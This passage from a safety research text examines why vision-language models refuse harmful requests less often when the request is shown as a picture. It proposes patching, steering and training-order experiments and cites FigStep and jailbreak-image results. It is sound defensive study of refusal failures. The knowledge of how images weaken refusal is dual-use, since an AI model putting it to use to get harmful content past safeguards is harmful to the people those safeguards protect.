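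Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared several corrections on the same five models. Subtracting any of three vectors raised the refusal rate on FigStep requests from 40.9% to 56.1%, 65.5% or 72.5%, depending on the vector. Random vectors of the same length left it at 40.9%. The three vectors are based on different explanations of what goes wrong, so we can't tell from their success which explanation is right.

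Probes don't identify the fault either, because a model may not use the information they detect, as Foo and Lee found in a speech model. Results from different studies are also hard to combine. For example, Zou et al. and D'Incà et al. seem to disagree about whether images move states towards refusal, but they used different models, prompts and directions.

### What each account predicts

The table shows the results we would expect if each explanation were the only cause of a gap. The harmfulness signal is the difference between a harmful picture and a similar harmless one, measured along a harmfulness direction. "Undoing the average shift" means removing the average effect of an image, estimated from harmless inputs only.

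| Account | Typed request with a blank image | Typed request in mild words | Harmfulness signal in pictures | Undoing the average shift | Backbone frozen during image training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Refuses | Refuses | Weak | No effect | Gap remains |
| Erosion | Refuses less than the backbone | Refuses less than the backbone | Strong | No effect | No gap |
| Displacement | Answers | Refuses | Strong | Restores refusal | Gap remains |
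| Recognition without refusal | Refuses | Refuses | Strong | No effect | Gap remains |
| Wording | Refuses | Answers | Weak or strong | No effect | Gap remains |

The coverage explanation has no row because it explains why training didn't remove the fault, not what the fault is. Some accounts overlap. For example, Wei and colleagues propose that the image itself stops the model from refusing requests it recognises as harmful. If a blank image can also do this, the model will behave as the displacement account predicts.

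### The same request in seven forms

Some of these predictions concern only the model's replies. To test them, we could take 300 harmful requests that a picture can convey, along with 300 similar harmless ones, and present each in seven forms:

- typed plainly
- typed in milder words, such as "Explain how to get into my neighbour's house without them finding out"
- typed plainly, with a blank image attached
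- written out in an image
- shown as a picture, with a neutral instruction to list the steps
- typed as a description of that picture, with the same instruction
- spoken

We ask the model in a separate conversation what the user wants help with, and keep only the requests it identifies correctly in every form. If we asked in the same conversation, the model's description would put the harm into words before it refused or complied. The comparison by Li and colleagues had no such check.

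The scoring should also record why the model refuses, because a reply such as "I can't tell what is happening in this picture" is a refusal but not a response to harm. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked harmless questions that the image could not answer and sorted the replies into attempted answers, refusals for lack of evidence, refusals for safety, and refusals without a clear reason. Telling three models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised their total refusal rates by 19 to 45 points, and the rates changed by up to 15 points depending on whether this instruction came before or after the question. The neutral instruction should therefore have the same wording and position in every form that uses it.

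If a blank image lowers refusal about as much as writing the request in an image does, displacement is the likely cause. If the model answers the mild wording as often as the picture, this supports the wording account. To test for erosion in an adapted model, we also give the typed versions to its original backbone. The encoding and recognition-without-refusal accounts both predict that the model will refuse the typed description but answer the picture, and that a blank image will make no difference, so we can't separate them without looking inside the model.

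### Moving states between runs

Activation patching can show what an image run lacks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that what a patch tests depends on its direction. Copying a state from a refused typed run into an answered image run tests whether that state is enough to restore refusal, while the reverse copy tests whether the model needs the typed run's own state to refuse.

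These tests can give different results, so it is worth patching in both directions. Suppose refusal requires representations of both a burglary and a request for instructions, and the image run lacks both. Restoring only one of them in the image run would not produce a refusal, but removing either from the typed run would stop the refusal.

Copying the state at the last position is simple because both prompts end with the same template token. The useful result is the earliest layer at which the patch restores refusal. Success in a late layer is unsurprising, since by then the state contains the results of nearly all earlier processing. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches this position in both directions between runs with the same image but different instructions, which rules out differences between images as the cause.

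Patching at the image positions is harder, because a typed request may have a dozen tokens and an image several hundred. Instead of copying states one by one, we can add one of two average differences to every image position:

content vector = mean(typed harmful tokens) − mean(typed harmless tokens)

shift vector = mean(typed harmless tokens) − mean(image tokens for the same harmless requests)

The content vector adds the text representation of harm, while the shift vector moves image states towards text states without adding that representation. Xu and colleagues added the whole average state of a caption, which mixes these two changes. If the shift vector alone restores refusal, the result supports the displacement explanation. If only the content vector restores refusal, displacement can't be the whole cause, although adding the representation of harm may also raise refusal under several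 other explanations.

Some evidence suggests that vectors from text can work at image positions. *Through the LENS* (2026) reports that, at layer 8 of LLaVA, steering image tokens towards concepts found mainly in text worked about as well as steering them towards concepts found mainly in images. But the best positions to patch may depend on the model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a test that used pictures such as a blue banana and replaced the model's states at one layer with states from a picture with the usual colour. Replacing states only at text positions changed at most 2% of answers in nine models. Replacing them only at image positions kept almost the full effect in the LLaVA family but 70% of it in Qwen2-VL, possibly because Qwen2-VL had already moved some of the image's content to text positions.

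The source and destination layers should be the same, because moving states between layers can damage the model. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) moved states from early layers of Qwen2-VL-2B into its last three layers. Moving text states lowered the model's output score from 15.8 to about 2 or less, while moving image states changed it by at most 0.65. The patching method also has to suit the architecture. Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, receives visual information through separate cross-attention layers rather than as extra tokens in the prompt (*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

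The refusal margin G is a good continuous measure for these tests, but a patch that damages the model can appear to restore some refusal. G is usually negative when the model answers an image request, and damage that makes all first words more equally likely moves G towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well as their difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corruption method can change the results.

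### One experiment under two accounts

In the earlier toy model, the typed burglary request scores 8.0, the typed painting request scores 3.0, and the boundary is 5.3. Two versions of this model both answer a photograph of the burglary request. In the displacement model, every image lowers the score by 3. In the encoding model, images cause no shift but shrink the difference between harmful and harmless requests from 5 to 1.5.

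The table shows the coordinates of the photographed requests after three corrections.

| Correction | Displacement model, burglary | Displacement model, painting | Encoding model, burglary | Encoding model, painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0, answers | 0.0, answers | 4.5, answers | 3.0, answers |
| Add 1 along the refusal direction | 6.0, refuses | 1.0, answers | 5.5, refuses | 4.0, answers |
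| Copy the typed run's coordinate | 8.0, refuses | 3.0, answers | 8.0, refuses | 3.0, answers |
| Undo the shift measured on the painting request | 8.0, refuses | 3.0, answers | 4.5, answers | 3.0, answers |

Adding 1 or copying the coordinate repairs both models and leaves the harmless request alone, so trying only these corrections would reveal nothing about the cause. Undoing the shift separates the models, because the photographed painting request scores 3 points lower than the typed one in the displacement model but the same in the encoding model. The correction is therefore 3 points in the displacement model and zero in the encoding model.

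The size of the correction has to be set using harmless inputs. If the researcher instead increases it until refusal returns, the test becomes the same as adding an arbitrary amount along the refusal direction, which restores refusal in both models.

Suppose each model refuses 80 of 200 harmful pictures before any correction. Undoing the shift might raise this to 170 in the displacement model and 82 in the encoding model. A rise to 125 would suggest that displacement explains part of the failure.

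### Measuring recognition in pictures

To separate encoding from recognition without refusal, we need to test whether the model recognises that the user is asking for harmful help. Lee, Shu and Xiong's work on combinations of picture and instruction suggests that detecting a burglar in the picture isn't enough. We can pair each of two pictures, a burglar forcing a door and a person painting one, with each of two instructions, "List the steps for doing this" and "What time of day is it here?" Of the four combinations, only the burglar with the request for steps is harmful.

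Let h be the harmfulness coordinate for each combination. The signal for the harmful request is

[h(burglar, steps) − h(painter, steps)] − [h(burglar, time) − h(painter, time)]

The second bracket subtracts the effect of a burglar simply being in the picture. If the four coordinates are 7, 2, 4 and 2, in the order of the formula, the signal is (7 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 3. We also compute this quantity along the refusal direction, and repeat both measurements with typed descriptions instead of pictures.

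We read harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues do. The picture has to come before the instruction so that the instruction's tokens can attend to it. We should compute the harmfulness direction from typed prompts, chosen so that the model refuses the same share of harmful prompts as harmless ones. Otherwise, the direction could simply encode refusal.

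If the harmfulness signal is as strong for pictures as for descriptions but the refusal signal is much weaker, this supports the explanation that the model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse. If both signals are weak in pictures that pass the comprehension check, the encoding explanation is more likely. We also need to show that the harmfulness signal affects refusal in text, so we reduce it in typed requests and check whether the model refuses less. If its refusal rate stays the same, the signal probably carries information about harm that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse.

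### Settling the sign of the shift

Yin and colleagues have run part of the experiment that would settle whether images push hidden states towards refusal or away from it. They measured the average change in hidden state when an image accompanies a request, at three layers in each of five models: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B. Ordinary images and images from jailbreak benchmarks shifted the states in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.99, as we would expect if the presence of an image mattered more than its content. On 63 prompts at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the average shift raised refusal from 15.9% to 61.9%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

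The shift also had a positive cosine with a refusal direction from text at every layer they tested, averaging 0.35. But they don't make the sign of that direction clear. They define it as the difference between refused and answered prompts, which suggests that images shift the model towards refusal. Yet they subtract it to restore refusal, and they describe both vectors as following an axis from refusal to compliance. If the direction runs that way, images shift the model away from refusal, which fits their results better.

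The 15 results are also not fully independent, because they come from three layers in each of five models, and results from the same model tend to have the same sign. Yin and colleagues calculate that 15 positive signs would occur by chance about once in 33,000 times, but if we count each model only once, the chance is 1 in 32.

Two of the vectors Yin and colleagues tested also differ from the published ones. For CMRM, Liu, Shang and colleagues compared the same request with and without an image, but Yin and colleagues compared typed requests that the model refused with ones it answered. For ShiftDC, Zou and colleagues used the direction between safe and unsafe text, but Yin and colleagues subtracted the average shift for ordinary images from the average shift for jailbreak images.

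The choice of prompts also limits what the average shift can show. Yin and colleagues kept only requests that the models refused as text. If the models answered many of these when an image was added, the average shift includes the change from refusing to answering, whatever caused it. Subtracting the shift would then restore refusal under several of the explanations.

The size of the effect depends even more on how refusals are counted. The models refused 11 to 32% of the prompts with jailbreak images when judged by the first words of their replies, but 81 to 95% when judged by Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting the shift raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points under the first measure and 8 under the second.

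A full test would include LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, since the conflicting findings come partly from these models. We would compute the directions defined by Zou et al., Guo et al. and D'Incà et al. exactly as published, using the same typed prompts, and orient each so that adding it makes the model refuse more. We would then measure how far a blank image shifts harmful and harmless requests along each direction, as a fraction of the distance between typed harmful and harmless requests. If the sign of the shift differs between directions within one model, the definitions explain the conflict. If the sign is the same for all directions within each model but differs between models, the conflict comes from differences between the models.

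### Training one backbone in different orders

Comparisons between finished models can't isolate erosion, because the models differ in many other ways. A controlled test would give four copies of one base language model the same written safety examples and the same image training. Two copies would get the safety tuning before the image training, and two would get it after. Within each pair, one copy's backbone would be frozen during image training and the other's would be trainable.

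If erosion causes the gap, the gap should appear only in the copy that gets safety tuning first and then has its backbone trained on images. That copy should also refuse typed requests less often, or at least with a lower margin G. The copy that gets safety tuning first and then keeps its backbone frozen refuses typed requests exactly as it did before, so any gap there must have another cause. Lee and colleagues froze only some of the layers, so their test was less clear.

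Further training might weaken refusal even without images, so a fifth copy should get the safety tuning and then an equal amount of harmless text training. Freezing the backbone can make a model worse at understanding images, so all comparisons should use only requests that every copy understands. Each version needs several training runs, because runs on the same data can differ by chance.

### Training on one modality and testing on another

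Studies of whether safety training carries over between modalities have used different requests and different amounts of data for each modality. Guo and colleagues tested a model on audio after safety training on images, but didn't train a comparable model on audio.

To compare modalities fairly, we could take 2,000 requests, half of them harmless, and prepare each as typed text, as a picture with an instruction, and as speech. We would train one copy of the model on each form and a fourth on an equal mixture of the three, with the same total number of examples and the same target replies for every copy. We would then test each copy on all three forms, using kinds of harm that were not in the training data.

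To avoid a shortcut like the one Chen and colleagues found in VLGuard, harmful and harmless pictures should come with exactly the same instructions.

If each copy becomes safer only in the modality it was trained on, the model needs examples from every modality, as the simplest coverage explanation predicts. If training on text improves safety on speech but not on images, a plausible reason is that the model forms internal transcripts of speech. If a copy also refuses more harmless requests in a modality it wasn't trained on, at least some of the improvement comes from a general tendency to refuse.

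### Controls that share the structure of the data

A random vector is a weak control because it usually has almost no component along the refusal direction. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only about 10/√4096 ≈ 0.16 along any given direction. Almost any vector derived from real data could therefore have a larger effect.

A better control is a direction computed in the same way as the one being tested, but between groups that don't differ in the property under study. Foo and Lee computed such directions between groups of harmless recordings. Ablating them changed the refusal margin by 0.47 on average and by up to 1.89, far more than ablating random directions did. Foo and Lee's main effect at layer 16 is much larger than these control effects, but the −1.79 they measured with natural harmless prompts is no larger in magnitude than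 the largest control effect.

As another control of this kind, Suresh and colleagues shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered" within each category of question and recompute the direction. The prompts and topics stay the same, so only the link to refusal disappears. For images, we could also use the direction between two sets of harmless pictures with different subjects.

Self-repair can hide a real effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that backup components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. The first of Li and colleagues' three search rounds found only 38 to 78% of the text safety neurons they eventually identified. Ablating several layers together reduces this problem, but one important layer may then cause most of the effect. Repeating the test with each layer left out of the ablation in turn would show whether it does. *Make Mechanistic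 Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also recommends repeating patching experiments with other metrics, random seeds and sets of prompts.

### Sample size and mixed causes

Suppose a correction turns 15% of a model's replies from answers into refusals and 5% from refusals into answers, so refusals rise by 10 points. With 63 requests, the 95% margin of error is about ±11 points, so we couldn't be sure that the correction helped. With 200 requests it is ±6 points, and with 800 it is ±3. If only 60% of requests pass the comprehension check, we need to start with about 333 to keep 200. To compare adapted models with natively multimodal models in general, we need many models of each kind, however many requests we use.

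A model can also have several faults, and correcting them one at a time may reveal none of them. In the toy example, the displacement fault lowers the coordinate of a photographed burglary request by 3 points and the encoding fault lowers it by 3.5, so it falls from 8.0 to 1.5. Correcting only the displacement raises it to 4.5, and correcting only the encoding raises it to 5.0. The model still answers in both cases and refuses only after both corrections, so the experiments should test corrections together as well as separately.

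### What outsiders can test on closed models

For closed models, outside researchers can compare the seven forms of a request, but they can't patch hidden states or measure directions in them, because the companies don't give them access. They also can't repeat the original training in a different order. The companies could run these experiments themselves.

Even differences between replies are harder to interpret, because a separate filter may block a request before the model answers. The company may also update the model during the study, so researchers should mix the seven forms in random order instead of finishing one form before starting the next. They can still use a blank image to detect displacement and mild wording to detect dependence on words. But if a closed model understands a harmful picture and answers it, outsiders can't tell whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised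 it and answered anyway.
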